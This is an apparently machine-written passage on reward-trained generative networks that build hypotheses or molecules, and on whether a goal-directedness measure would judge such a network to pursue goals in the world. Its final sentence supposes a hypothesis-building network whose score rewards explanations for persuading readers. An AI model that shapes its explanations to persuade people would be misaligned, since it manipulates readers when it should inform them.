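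Deleu and colleagues tested their results on three inference problems: sampling from factor graphs with six variables, inferring the structure of a five-variable network by adding one arrow at a time, and finding evolutionary trees that require few mutations. Methods that are equivalent in theory performed similarly overall. The proofs assume that each action has only one possible result, as adding an arrow to a network does, so optimism about lucky outcomes doesn't arise.

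The lawn network's actions only add causes to a hypothesis about a lawn that is already wet. A researcher who reverse-engineered the network could still find actions, rewards, values and a policy, and might conclude that it had goals in the world. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues would give the network a positive score for the finished hypothesis and zero for the lawn. The network can also meet the condition on origin, even though it was trained only with reward, because the reward measured how well each hypothesis fitted fixed evidence.

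Tiapkin and colleagues used the same methods to generate molecules that bind to a specific protein, and a trained model scored how well each one would bind. If a laboratory makes those molecules and gives them to patients, the network is selecting outputs for their effect in the world. A network that builds hypotheses would do the same if its score rewarded explanations for persuading readers.
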